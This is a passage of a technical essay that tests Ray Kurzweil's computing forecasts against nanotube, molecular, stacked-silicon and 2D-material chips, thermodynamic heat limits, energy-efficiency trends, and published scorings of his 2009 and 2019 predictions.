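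From 2013 to 2019, the number of transistors in a nanotube processor doubled about every 11 months, faster than Moore's law. At that rate, a processor built in 2024 would have had more than half a million, but the 2024 accelerator needed only 3,000. The growth rate comes from two research prototypes, which don't establish a trend because each team builds what it needs to test an idea.

Circuit density is a better comparison. In 2023, researchers at Peking University made individual nanotube transistors about as compact as those of silicon's 10-nanometre generation. But their six-transistor memory cell occupied 0.976 square micrometres, about as much as a cell from silicon's 90-nanometre generation, which manufacturers introduced in the early 2000s. By this measure, nanotube circuits were about twenty years behind silicon, although the best individual transistors were much closer.

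### Nanotubes in a commercial factory

Carbon nanotubes have advanced furthest as an addition to silicon. At a 2019 meeting of the US defence research agency DARPA, Shulaker showed a wafer made in a commercial chip factory with layers of nanotube transistors and memory, according to IEEE Spectrum's *First 3D Nanotube and RRAM ICs Come Out of Foundry*.

By 2025, a team from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT had made a more complete chip at SkyWater Technology in Minnesota. The chip has nanotube transistors and memory cells above silicon circuits, and no manufacturing step after the silicon layer exceeds 415 °C. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025), it reads memory and computes four times as fast as a flat design with the same area and delay.

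The fourfold gain is a fair test of layering, because both designs use the same 90- and 130-nanometre technology. It isn't a fourfold gain over modern chips, which have far smaller transistors. The gain is also per unit of area rather than per dollar, so if the extra layers doubled the chip's cost, its price-performance would only double.

Larger gains are still projections. Penn Engineering's *Scientists and U.S. Foundry Achieve 3D Chip Breakthrough to Accelerate AI* (2025) reports that simulated chips with more layers ran AI programs up to 12 times faster than flat ones. The team also sees a way to improve the energy-delay product 100- to 1,000-fold, but has not built a chip that does so.

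In 2026, another Peking University group stacked n-type nanotube transistors directly on p-type ones, so each pair takes up the area of one transistor. TrendForce's *Chinese Team Achieved Major Breakthrough in Carbon Nanotube CFET Architecture* (2026) reports that the group built basic logic gates, a four-transistor memory cell and a five-stage ring oscillator. The two types of transistor matched closely and worked at 0.2 to 1 volt. This is good progress on an old problem, though only in very small circuits.

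Silicon is also still improving. In June, IBM (2026) announced a research chip with nearly 100 billion silicon transistors in an area the size of a fingernail. The chip stacks transistors, and IBM expects at least ten more years of improvement, so nanotubes will have to compete with layered silicon as well as flat chips.

### Circuits made from single molecules

Nanotube transistors are only partly molecular. The nanotube is one large molecule, but manufacturers still pattern the contacts and gates much as they do on silicon. Single-molecule electronics would instead use a small molecule, designed by a chemist, as the complete working part.

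In 1974, Arieh Aviram of IBM and Mark Ratner of New York University proposed a molecule that would act as a diode, letting electrons pass much more readily in one direction than in the other. One end of the molecule gives up electrons easily, the other end accepts them easily, and an insulating bridge separates the two. Diodes can perform some logic but cannot amplify a signal. Because signals get weaker at each step, a large circuit also needs transistors or something similar to restore them.

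Memory seemed an easier goal. In a crossbar memory, one set of parallel wires lies across another, with a layer of molecules between them. Applying a voltage at a crossing changes its resistance, which stores a bit. In 2007, James Heath, Fraser Stoddart and their colleagues made a crossbar with 160,000 crossings at a density of 100 billion per square centimetre. Each crossing was about 33 nanometres wide and contained many molecules. A large share of the crossings did not work, so the team had to find the ones that did and use software to avoid the rest.

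It was also hard to tell whether the molecules did the switching. In 2004, Duncan Stewart and colleagues at Hewlett-Packard compared devices containing molecules designed to switch with devices containing a simple fatty acid. Both kinds of device switched in much the same way, which suggested that changes at the metal electrodes were responsible.

The most impressive early results were fraudulent. In 2001, Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs reported transistors whose channels were a single layer of molecules, and then devices in which individual molecules seemed to do the switching. These devices appeared to provide the amplification that a diode lacks. *Science* named molecular circuits its breakthrough of the year, partly because of this work. Other laboratories could not reproduce the results, and physicists noticed that graphs of supposedly different experiments contained identical noise.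 In September 2002, an investigating committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases it examined. Schön had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted most of his original data.

Physicists now routinely measure the current through single molecules by stretching a thin gold wire until it breaks and letting a molecule bridge the gap. They repeat this thousands of times, because the current depends on exactly how the last few gold atoms hold the molecule. Some groups have made single-molecule transistors, but a computer would need billions of nearly identical contacts, and nobody has built even a simple processor from such transistors. Chips with thousands of single-molecule sensors exist, but they use silicon circuits for computing.

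### What forecasters promised

In his 2002 talk at Edge, Kurzweil expected computing to move into the third dimension in "ten or 15 years" (between 2012 and 2017). The layered gas sensor appeared at the end of that period, but only as a laboratory prototype. Manufacturers were already selling memory chips with many layers by then, but these were silicon.

Kurzweil's claim that molecular computing would arrive well before Moore's law ended could still prove true, but mainly because silicon has lasted longer than he expected. In 2001 he predicted that the law would end by 2019 at the latest. If it had, no nanotube processor would have been ready to replace silicon, since the best one in 2019 had fewer than 15,000 transistors.

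Kurzweil's shortest-term forecast was the least successful. He told an audience that a nanotube circuit was "due to hit the market next year" (Kurzweil, 2007). He did not name a product, but Nantero, one of the companies Jurvetson had invested in, was developing nanotube memory at the time. In Nantero's design, one voltage pulse brings nanotubes into contact, which lowers the resistance, and another separates them. The tubes stay in place without power, so the memory keeps its data.

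No nanotube memory went on general sale in 2008. Fujitsu's chip business licensed Nantero's design in 2016 and planned a product for the end of 2018, but nanotube memory has not become a standard part of computers. Wide adoption would still have been weak evidence for nanotube processors, because a memory cell can tolerate slower switching and does not need matched n- and p-type transistors.

Researchers in the field have also been too optimistic. In 2019, MIT News' *MIT engineers build advanced microprocessor out of carbon nanotubes* quoted Shulaker as saying that the question was no longer if, but when, and that chips made entirely from nanotubes might be on sale in less than five years. In 2023, Si and colleagues still described nanotube circuits as in their infancy, with unsolved problems of reliability and lifespan.

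They suggested starting with 90-nanometre chips for special uses, such as sensors and radiation-resistant electronics. That would be a sensible first market, as hearing aids were for the transistor. Buyers might pay more for properties silicon lacks, and manufacturers could gain experience before competing on price. A foundry can now make the necessary layers, but experience with sensors would only partly prepare it to make processors with billions of nanotube transistors.

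## Stacked chips, rival materials and the limits set by heat

Computing hardware is already built in three dimensions, but in silicon rather than carbon nanotubes, and with many more layers in memory than in processors. The newest flash memory chips have more than 400 layers of cells, while IBM's stacked logic has two layers of transistors. Cost explains much of the gap, because adding a layer costs much less in flash than in logic. Heat is the other obstacle to stacking, and it also provides a test of Kurzweil's sixth premise, that the physical limits of computing are too far away to matter this century.

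### Flash memory in hundreds of layers

Flash memory stores data as electrons in cells that hold them even when the power is off. For years, manufacturers fitted more cells onto a chip by shrinking them. The Japanese company Kioxia, formerly Toshiba Memory, reached 15 nanometres, according to its *What is the 3D Flash Memory “BiCS FLASH™”?*. At such sizes, current can leak between neighbouring cells, and each cell holds so few electrons that a small leak can corrupt the data.

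Stacking complete layers of cells would have avoided further shrinking, but each layer would have needed its own expensive patterning. In 2007, *Bit Cost Scalable Technology with Punch and Plug Process* presented a cheaper method. Engineers coat a wafer with alternating sheets of conductor and insulator. They then etch holes through the whole stack, line the holes with a film that traps electrons, and fill them with conducting columns. A memory cell forms wherever a column passes through a conducting sheet, so one hole creates a cell in every layer.

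Kioxia's flash chips went from 48 layers in 2015 to 162 in 2022, and it recently began mass-producing a version with 332, according to TrendForce's *Kioxia Steps Up AI NAND Competition With South Korean Rivals* (2026). Its layer count has therefore doubled about every four years. TrendForce's *Samsung Unveils Industry-First 400+ Layer V10 BV-NAND* (2026) reports that Samsung's latest chip stores about 58 percent more data per unit of area than its predecessor, which entered mass production in April 2024. That is a gain of about 22 percent a year. SemiAnalysis puts the average annual gain since flash makers began stacking layers in 2013 at 30 percent.

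Flash memory is an example of the pattern in premise 3. The flat version was approaching a physical limit, a new arrangement was ready, and growth continued. But flash chips store data rather than process it, so this growth isn't counted in computations per second.

Stacking is also getting harder. imec's *NAND flash, industry's primary storage technology* mentions projections of about 1,000 layers by 2030, in a stack about 30 micrometres thick. The holes through the stack must keep the same width all the way down, which makes etching slower and more expensive. Samsung already builds its 400-layer chip in three stacks.

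### What an extra layer costs

Kioxia has a simple model of when stacking saves money, and Cutress (2019), in *Kioxia*, published figures that closely reproduce it. Suppose that a chip with one layer costs 1 and each extra layer adds *v*. If extra layers cause no losses, the cost per bit of a chip with *n* layers is

[(1 − v) + n × v] / n.

As *n* grows, this approaches *v*. An extra layer of flash adds only about 5 percent to the cost, so stacking can cut the cost per bit by a factor of up to 20. Even in this excellent case, the storage a dollar buys can double just over four times. Any further gain has to come from cheaper layers or more bits per layer.

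Kioxia compared flash with memory built one layer at a time, such as Intel and Micron's 3D XPoint. In such memory, each extra layer adds 30 percent to the cost, takes away 2 percent of the usable area and ruins 6 percent of the chips. The losses of area and working chips compound. The table gives the cost per bit relative to a single layer of the same memory.

| Layers | Flash | Memory built layer by layer |
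|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.29 | about 0.6 |
| 12 | 0.13 | about 1 |
| 64 | 0.06 | about 50 |

Kioxia sells flash, so it had a reason to make its rival look bad, and manufacturers could reduce the losses with practice. But the same reasoning applies to processors, which are probably in a worse position than either kind of memory. Flash has the same simple pattern in every layer, so one etch can serve them all. Each layer of logic has its own circuits, so engineers have to pattern its transistors and wires separately. If the second layer costs as much as the first, stacking doubles the number of transistors per square millimetre but leaves the cost of each transistor unchanged.

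Denser chips can still be better value because signals travel shorter distances, but this benefit is hard to repeat. Doubling the number of transistors every two years for twenty years by stacking alone would take a chip from one layer to 1,024.

### Stacked memory and bonded chips

The processors in AI data centres already work alongside stacked memory. Manufacturers make ordinary memory chips, thin them, stack them and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon. They then place several stacks next to the processor in the same package. NVIDIA gives its Rubin chip 288 gigabytes of this memory, which can deliver 19.2 terabytes a second. According to Lockwood, the company plans a larger version for 2027 with 16 stacks, each reportedly 12 chips high.

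These stacks are fast but expensive per bit. A stack of 12 needs 12 finished chips, which must then be joined. If each of the 11 joints succeeded 99 percent of the time, about one stack in ten would still fail. Stacking has also created a new bottleneck. Stacked memory and advanced packaging, rather than the processor chips themselves, limited the production of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

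Flash makers have begun to join whole wafers too. They make the memory cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then bond the two. According to TweakTown, this reduces damage to the circuits during stacking. It also lets engineers use a different manufacturing process for each wafer.

Heat is already a problem in stacks of only a dozen layers. Samsung says its next generation of stacked memory will have 20 percent lower thermal resistance, so the same flow of heat will raise its temperature 20 percent less.

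### IBM's stacked transistors

IBM's research chip of June 2026 stacks the transistors themselves. The n-type and p-type transistors of a CMOS circuit normally sit side by side, but IBM makes them in two layers by bonding one wafer on top of another, and staggers them like bricks. According to IBM Research's *What is a nanostack?*, each type can then have the channel material that suits it best.

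The chip holds nearly 100 billion transistors, at almost twice the density of the one IBM announced in 2021. Under Moore's law, the density would have risen more than fivefold in those five years. The working circuit IBM describes is an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, so a full processor is still some way off.

IBM calls this 0.7-nanometre technology, but such names no longer correspond to any physical dimension, as The Next Web's *IBM says it has built the first sub-1nm chip technology* (2026) points out. The wires that connect the transistors are about 16 to 18 nanometres apart.

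The expected energy savings are unclear because IBM gives two different figures. Its announcement projects up to 50 percent more performance or 70 percent greater energy efficiency than its 2021 technology, while its explainer describes chips that use 70 percent less energy. A 70 percent gain in efficiency cuts energy use by only about 41 percent. If twice as many transistors share the same area and work at the same speed, heat per square millimetre would rise by about 18 percent based on the announcement, but fall by 40 percent based on the explainer.

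IBM's researchers also estimate that an AI chip made this way could perform 9,000 trillion operations a second, six times as many as "today's popular AI accelerators" (IBM Research's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip*). Doubling the density and raising the speed by 50 percent would give only a threefold increase. And NVIDIA already rates its Rubin chip at 17,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers.

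IBM sees a path to production in as little as five years, and to further improvement until 2040. Five years looks optimistic, because IBM expects wide use of its 2-nanometre generation only near the end of the decade, with two more generations due before this one. Its engineers also still need a bonding layer that conducts heat better, new inspection methods and new design software.

### Channels a few atoms thick

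Besides carbon nanotubes, possible replacements for silicon include compounds, such as molybdenum disulphide, that form flat sheets a few atoms thick. Such a sheet, like a nanotube, makes a thin channel that a gate can easily shut off. With the sheets, engineers also avoid having to sort metallic tubes from semiconducting ones and line up hundreds of tubes in each micrometre.

In June 2026 the Belgian research centre imec, the equipment maker ASML and the chip maker TSMC presented n-type and p-type transistors made with 2D materials on one 300-millimetre wafer, the size that modern factories use. Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route for industry-ready 2D-material-based transistors* (2026) reports that they made tungsten contacts in trenches, laid the 2D sheet over them, and added the gate last. Neighbouring gates were 50 nanometres apart from centre to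 centre, close to the 48 nanometres of silicon's 3-nanometre generation. The process can also put these transistors on top of finished circuits, so 2D materials are another candidate for stacking.

Ninety-four percent of the transistors worked, meaning that each one's highest current was more than 100,000 times its lowest. This is a good yield for a new material on an industrial wafer, but far too low for a processor. At that rate, only 69 percent of six-transistor memory cells would work, and a chip with a billion transistors would have 60 million faulty ones.

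The imec transistors were also wide, up to 650 nanometres. Engineers had feared that damage at the edges would make narrower channels perform worse. Researchers at Stanford and at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have since made channels only 25 nanometres wide that worked as well as much wider ones, according to ETN.

The sheets lag behind nanotubes in one respect, because nobody has yet used these industrial transistors in a processor. But TSMC and ASML are central to the existing supply chain, so their involvement would make the material easier to adopt if it proves good enough. This strengthens the case that silicon has possible successors, but makes nanotubes less likely to replace it.

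### Is layered silicon the sixth paradigm?

Kurzweil's 2001 list of possible successors included three-dimensional silicon chips, so layered silicon could count as one. On this reading, he was right about the direction chips would take.

The case is much weaker if a new paradigm needs a new kind of switch, because IBM's stacked transistors are still silicon transistors.

The prediction has come true for storage but not yet for computation. Layered flash gave storage a new source of growth that has lasted more than a decade. Stacking has so far roughly doubled the density of logic in the laboratory, and there is no evidence yet that it lowers the price per transistor. Two layers are also very far from circuits that fill a volume.

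### The Landauer limit

Cheap layers would still leave the problem of heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing information always releases some. A stored bit may be 0 or 1. Resetting it to 0 leaves one possible state where there were two. By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must make up for this by gaining possible states of their own, which they do by absorbing heat. The least heat that will do is

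E = k × T × ln 2,

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvins, a warm room, this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Running the computer cold doesn't save energy overall. Erasing a bit at 4 kelvins releases 75 times less heat than at room temperature, about 300 kelvins. But even a perfect refrigerator must do 74 joules of work to move one joule of that heat into the room, so the total energy is the same as at room temperature.

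Real switches need more energy than this minimum, because random thermal motion would keep flipping a bit held by so little energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times as much.

### A cubic inch of nanotubes

Heat is a bigger problem for a solid block of circuits than for a flat chip. If each cubic centimetre of a cube with side *L* produces heat at a rate *p*, and each square centimetre of its surface can shed heat at a rate *q*, the cube stays cool only if

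p × L³ ≤ 6 × q × L², or p ≤ 6q / L.

Doubling the side of the cube therefore halves the power each cubic centimetre can use. Adding more flat chips side by side does not lower this limit, because each chip adds its own surface to shed heat.

In 2001 Kurzweil claimed that one cubic inch of nanotube circuits would have a million times the computing power of a human brain. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, so the cube would perform 2 × 10^22.

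For comparison, based on NVIDIA's specifications, a 100-megawatt data centre full of its current Rubin chips performs 7 × 10^20 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That is one operation for every 1.4 × 10^-13 joules, including the energy used by the rest of the data centre. The figure is about 0.7 × 10^-13 joules with 4-bit numbers and about 6 × 10^-13 joules with 16-bit numbers.

At 10^-13 joules per operation, Kurzweil's cube would use 2 gigawatts. The world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The cube would have to shed its heat through a surface of 39 square centimetres, so each square centimetre would give off some 8,000 times as much heat as the same area of the Sun's surface.

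If cooling can instead remove 100 watts per square centimetre, the cube could use only about 3.9 kilowatts. That rate of cooling is slightly more than Nvidia's H100 needs, at 700 watts for about 8 square centimetres of silicon. With the efficiency of current chips, 3.9 kilowatts would be enough for two brains rather than a million. To reach a million, the cube would have to use no more than about 2 × 10^-19 joules per operation, some 70 times the Landauer limit for one bit.

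The factor of 70 is a smaller margin than it seems, because one operation involves many bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that even a very efficient circuit switches about 30 transistors to multiply two 4-bit numbers. At their lowest figure for a reliable switch, 3 × 10^-20 joules, those transistors alone would use more than four times the cube's energy limit per operation.

Engineers could improve cooling by pumping liquid through channels inside the cube, although the channels would take up room. If cooling improved tenfold, the limit would rise to 2 × 10^-18 joules, which the most efficient imaginable switches could meet if the wires used almost no energy. Kurzweil also had in mind a simpler calculation than a chip's multiplication. His cube is therefore not strictly impossible, but it would have to work very close to the limits of physics.

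The brain, Kurzweil's model for three-dimensional computing, avoids overheating by being slow. It uses about 20 watts, or 10^-15 joules per calculation by his count. That is about 100 times more efficient than Rubin, but a million brains would still use 20 megawatts. The cube would need to be about 5,000 times more efficient than the brain, as well as far more compact.

None of this prevents a computer with the power of a million brains, because its owner could spread the circuits over a large building. Kurzweil's forecast of price-performance does not depend on a dense cube either. But spreading the circuits out solves only the cooling problem. They would still use 2 gigawatts, which costs $200,000 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

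### Koomey's law and its slowdown

Computing's future heat output and electricity costs depend on how fast energy efficiency improves. Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, states that the number of computations per joule doubles about every 1.57 years. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a computation took about 100 joules in the 1940s and takes picojoules, or trillionths of a joule, on modern AI chips.

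Koomey later found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* attributed this to the end of Dennard scaling. Efficiency improves about 83-fold in a decade at the old rate and about 14-fold at the new one.

Later measurements mostly agree with the slower rate. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger reported in Electronic Design that servers running at full speed improved a little more slowly than that. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) found that the highest efficiency among supercomputers rose from 4.5 billion operations a second per watt in 2013 to 65 billion in 2023, with little improvement in the latest rankings. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the efficiency gain for leading AI supercomputers at 34 percent a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each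 year* (2024) reports a gain of 40 percent a year for AI chips alone.

| Hardware | Doubling time of energy efficiency | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computers from 1946 to 2000 | 1.6 years | Koomey |
| Computers after 2000 | 2.6 years | Koomey |
| Servers at full speed, 2009–2016 | 2.9 years | Electronic Design |
| Best supercomputers, 2013–2023 | 2.6 years | *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* |
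| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.4 years | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| AI chips | 2.1 years | Epoch AI |

For a while, energy savings in laptops and office servers masked the slowdown. These machines are idle most of the time, so manufacturers could save energy by switching off unused parts. Their efficiency in typical use kept doubling every 1.7 years until 2016. Koomey and Naffziger warned that this would end once idle machines used almost no power. Switching off unused parts does little for AI chips, because their owners keep them as busy as possible.

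Efficiency also grew at different rates with different devices. Koomey noted in *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis* that efficiency rose faster than average in the vacuum-tube era and during the change to transistors, and more slowly in the era of separate transistors. This is more evidence that growth depends partly on the device, contrary to premise 4.

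### How much silicon can still improve

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient silicon chips could ever become. A chip spends most of its energy on switching transistors and on charging the wires between them, so they added the two:

E = (Q × N) + (c × L × N × V²).

Here *Q* is the energy of one switch and *N* is the number of switches per operation. They assumed that each switch charges one wire of length *L*, with capacitance *c* per unit length, at voltage *V*.

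Smaller transistors use less energy, but the capacitance of each centimetre of wire has hardly changed since 2007. As a result, sending one bit across a chip can use more energy than a 16-bit arithmetic operation. Stacking can reduce this energy by shortening the wires.

Nobody knows the lowest possible value of each quantity, so Ho and colleagues assigned each a wide range and drew values at random many times. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule for 4-bit numbers, about 200 times as efficient as the H100. The uncertainty is about a factor of five in either direction, which puts the possible improvement between roughly 40-fold and 1,000-fold.

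At a doubling every 2.1 to 2.6 years, a 200-fold improvement takes 16 to 20 years. Counting from the H100's release in 2022, silicon would reach its ceiling around 2040, or between about 2033 and 2048 with the wider range. Rubin has not changed this estimate much. By NVIDIA's figures, a data centre of Rubin chips performs about 1.4 × 10^13 4-bit operations per joule, some 340 times below the ceiling, although this includes power used outside the chips.

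At that ceiling, and with the same cooling, Kurzweil's cubic inch could match about 900 brains, a thousandth of the computing power he described.

The ceiling also limits how cheap computing can become. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it for five years used about $3,000 of electricity. Price-performance counts only the hardware, so it could keep rising while the electricity cost per computation stayed the same. But the full cost of a computation could then fall at most 11-fold. If efficiency also improved 200-fold, the limit would be about 2,200-fold, which is about 11 halvings, or 19 years at the recent pace of price-performance improvement.

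A ceiling for silicon is consistent with Kurzweil's argument, since under premise 3 every technology has one. The estimate leaves out carbon nanotube wires, optical connections, analogue circuits and chips that compute inside their memory, any of which might do better. According to the 2026 paper on neuromorphic computing, further gains will also need new devices and materials. However, the Landauer limit applies to every device that erases bits.

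### Whether the limits matter this century

Premise 6 is easiest to check against the most generous limit. A device that erased just one bit per operation, at the Landauer limit, and wasted no other energy would be about 25 million times more efficient than Rubin is with 4-bit numbers. Reaching that efficiency would take between 24 and 25 doublings, or 51 to 64 years at recent rates, so efficiency would stop improving between about 2077 and 2090. If each operation needed 30 reliable switches, it would stop in the 2060s.

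Kurzweil's own projection reaches the limit much sooner. The curve that he fitted in 2001 gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys as

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

The next table shows the least power that such a machine would need if each calculation erased one bit.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Least power |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 2 × 10^22 | 55 watts |
| 2050 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.2 megawatts |
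| 2060 | 3 × 10^31 | 93 gigawatts |
| 2100 | 2 × 10^58 | 7 × 10^37 watts |

By 2060, a $1,000 computer would need three times the power of all the AI data centres of 2025. By 2100, it would need the power output of about 170 billion Suns. His curve therefore contradicts premise 6 for ordinary computing from around mid-century.

Steady exponential growth takes longer to reach the limits set by heat, because it needs far less energy in the later decades. Premise 6 is therefore reasonable for the next twenty or thirty years if something better replaces silicon, but not for the whole century unless computers stop erasing bits.

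### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer doesn't have to erase information to compute. An ordinary AND gate turns two bits into one, so its inputs can't always be recovered from its output. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover them. One such gate takes three bits, *a*, *b* and *c*. It leaves *a* and *b* unchanged and flips *c* only if both are 1. If *c* starts at 0, it becomes *a* AND *b*. Applying the gate again restores the original three bits.

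A long calculation done this way leaves behind many intermediate results, and erasing them would release the heat after all. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that the computer can avoid this by copying out the answer and then running the whole calculation backwards, which returns the intermediate bits to their starting values without erasing them.

The circuit must also recover its electrical energy. An ordinary chip connects each wire abruptly to the power supply or to ground, and loses the stored energy as heat. In adiabatic switching, the voltage rises and falls gradually. If the wire has resistance *R* and capacitance *C*, and the change takes a time *T* much longer than *R* × *C*, the loss is roughly

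C × V² × (R × C / T).

Switching that takes ten times as long wastes a tenth of the energy. This loss has no fixed minimum if switching is slow enough, but transistors also leak current, and a slower circuit leaks for longer.

Ho and colleagues left reversible computing out of their estimate because it would require a substantial redesign of silicon circuits. Signals have to arrive at carefully matched times, and the power supply has to take energy back as well as deliver it. These are engineering problems rather than laws of physics, so reversible computing is a way around the limit, though current processors don't use it.

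The main drawback of reversible computing is its slow gates. A computer whose gates run ten times slower needs ten times as many of them to do the same number of computations per second, plus extra gates to run the calculation backwards. If each gate costs the same as before, price-performance falls by at least a factor of ten, though the electricity bill shrinks. Reversible computers would therefore need extremely cheap transistors, probably in many layers, and manufacturers don't yet know how to add a layer of logic as cheaply as a layer of flash memory.

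## How past projections fared and how far ahead a trend can be trusted

Kurzweil draws a conclusion about future computers from premises that are mostly about existing ones. One way to judge that step is to check older forecasts that were made the same way and whose target dates have passed. Kurzweil's own forecasts are good ones to test because he published them with dates and numbers.

### Kurzweil's curve and the chips of 2025

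If *P* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, the double exponential that Kurzweil fitted in 2001 is

log₁₀ P = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

Its doubling time in years is approximately

T = 4.1 / 3.4^((year − 1900)/100).

| Year | log₁₀ P | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | −5.0 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
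| 2000 | 9.4 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 50,000 trillion | 0.9 years |

Epoch AI's average for AI chips at the end of 2025 is 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, or about 175 trillion 8-bit operations per second for $1,000. Kurzweil's projection for 2025 is almost 290 times higher. His curve passed 175 trillion in 2017, so real hardware was about eight years behind it.

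The size of the gap depends on how price and speed are measured. A thousand dollars in 2000 was worth roughly $1,900 in 2025, and adjusting for this inflation cuts the gap to a factor of about 150. But Epoch AI counts only the price of the chip or module, and uses the peak speed on the manufacturer's specification sheet, which real programs rarely reach. If a complete server cost twice as much as its chips and ran at half their peak speed, the gap would rise to about 600.

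Kurzweil's hundredfold allowance for the less demanding calculations of a neural network does not apply to AI chips, because their 8-bit operations are already that kind of calculation. Each one multiplies a signal by the strength of a connection or adds the result to a running total. Dividing the gap by 100 would almost close it, but would count the allowance twice, so the shortfall remains two to three orders of magnitude.

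Kurzweil's main mistake was expecting growth to keep accelerating. Continuing the average pace between his values for 1900 and 2000, a doubling every 2.1 years, gives only 10 trillion in 2025. AI chips exceed that by a factor of about 17, partly because they work with shorter numbers. That projection was therefore too low, but still closer than Kurzweil's.

If price-performance kept doubling every 1.7 years, as it has recently, the shortfall would grow to about 20,000-fold by 2035, and the delay would grow from eight years to about twelve. A delay in years sounds milder than the equivalent factor because the curve is steep.

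### Scoring the forecasts for 2009 and 2019

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct" (he expected them to come true within a couple of years), 17 partially correct and three wrong.

Kurzweil predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. IBM was building such a machine, Sequoia, but planned to start it in 2012. In October 2010, Sequoia's planned speed was nearly eight times that of the fastest working computer. A critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil considered it off by a few years. Both descriptions fit, because an eightfold shortfall is three doublings, which would take about three years at the pace Kurzweil expected.

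His defence of another prediction is weaker. He had written that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009, and he counted this as correct because many image sensors and chips with tiny moving parts used vertical stacking. But sensors are not the computing circuits he had in mind. He also cited analysts who expected chips with vertical connections through the silicon to make up 6 percent of the market by 2015, which is hardly common use.

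Scores also differ because people read the predictions differently. A discussion in *Assessing Kurzweil* points out that a sentence such as "computers are worn as jewellery" could mean always, usually, sometimes or at least once. Scorers also divide the same passage into different numbers of predictions, which can affect the percentage they count as correct.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies forecasts of AI, therefore asked other people to do the scoring. He had already studied the book as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014). He split its predictions for 2019 into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers rated them. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives these results:

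| Rating | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

An earlier assessment of the 2009 predictions found about as many right as wrong, far below the 86 percent that Kurzweil himself counted as right. But neither total is good evidence about price-performance, because most of the predictions are about other things. Many of the worst failures for 2019, for example, were about virtual reality.

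Two of the 2019 predictions bear directly on hardware. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional lattices of nanotubes to be a prevalent form of computing circuitry by then. The best nanotube processor of 2019 was a small research chip from MIT, which Harvard's *Publications* page describes as the most complex demonstration of any emerging nanotechnology beyond silicon. Engineers had by then been working on nanotube transistors for more than two decades, according to PBS's *A microprocessor made of carbon nanotubes says, "Hello, World!"* The prediction failed, and nobody can yet say how many years early it was.

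The other prediction was that by 2019 a $4,000 computer would match the brain, which Kurzweil estimated performs 20 quadrillion calculations a second. At the end of 2025, about $7,700, the equivalent of $4,000 in 1999, bought AI chips capable of about 1.3 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, a fifteenth of the forecast. Kurzweil had already become more cautious by 2001, and his curve from that year does not reach the forecast speed until 2022.

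Kurzweil's general reply is that his critics had said his predictions would take decades or centuries to come true, or never would, not that he was a few years early. He argued that if a computer does in 2033 what he expected in 2029, his view of the future was still essentially correct.

This is a fair answer to people who thought such machines were impossible, but Kurzweil studied trends to get timing right. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he tells audiences that technology businesses often fail because they release products at the wrong time. A company that planned around the 2001 curve would have expected almost 300 times as much computing for its money in 2025 as it could buy.

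### A random walk with drift

One forecaster's record can't show how reliable trends are in general. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and Japanese beer.

The usual way to project a trend is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of past costs. This treats each year's deviation as temporary, so a bad year has no effect on the next. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift, in which every year starts from wherever the last one ended:

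y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + noise.

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, the drift *μ* is its average yearly change, and the noise has a standard deviation of *K*. A setback therefore lasts unless later random gains cancel it.

To forecast *τ* years ahead, they take the latest cost and add *τ* times the average of the last *m* yearly changes. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Random shocks pile up, which contributes K²τ to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, and this mistake repeats every year, which contributes K²τ²/m. Together they give

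variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The error from the drift becomes the larger of the two once the forecast horizon, *τ*, exceeds the length of the past record, *m*.

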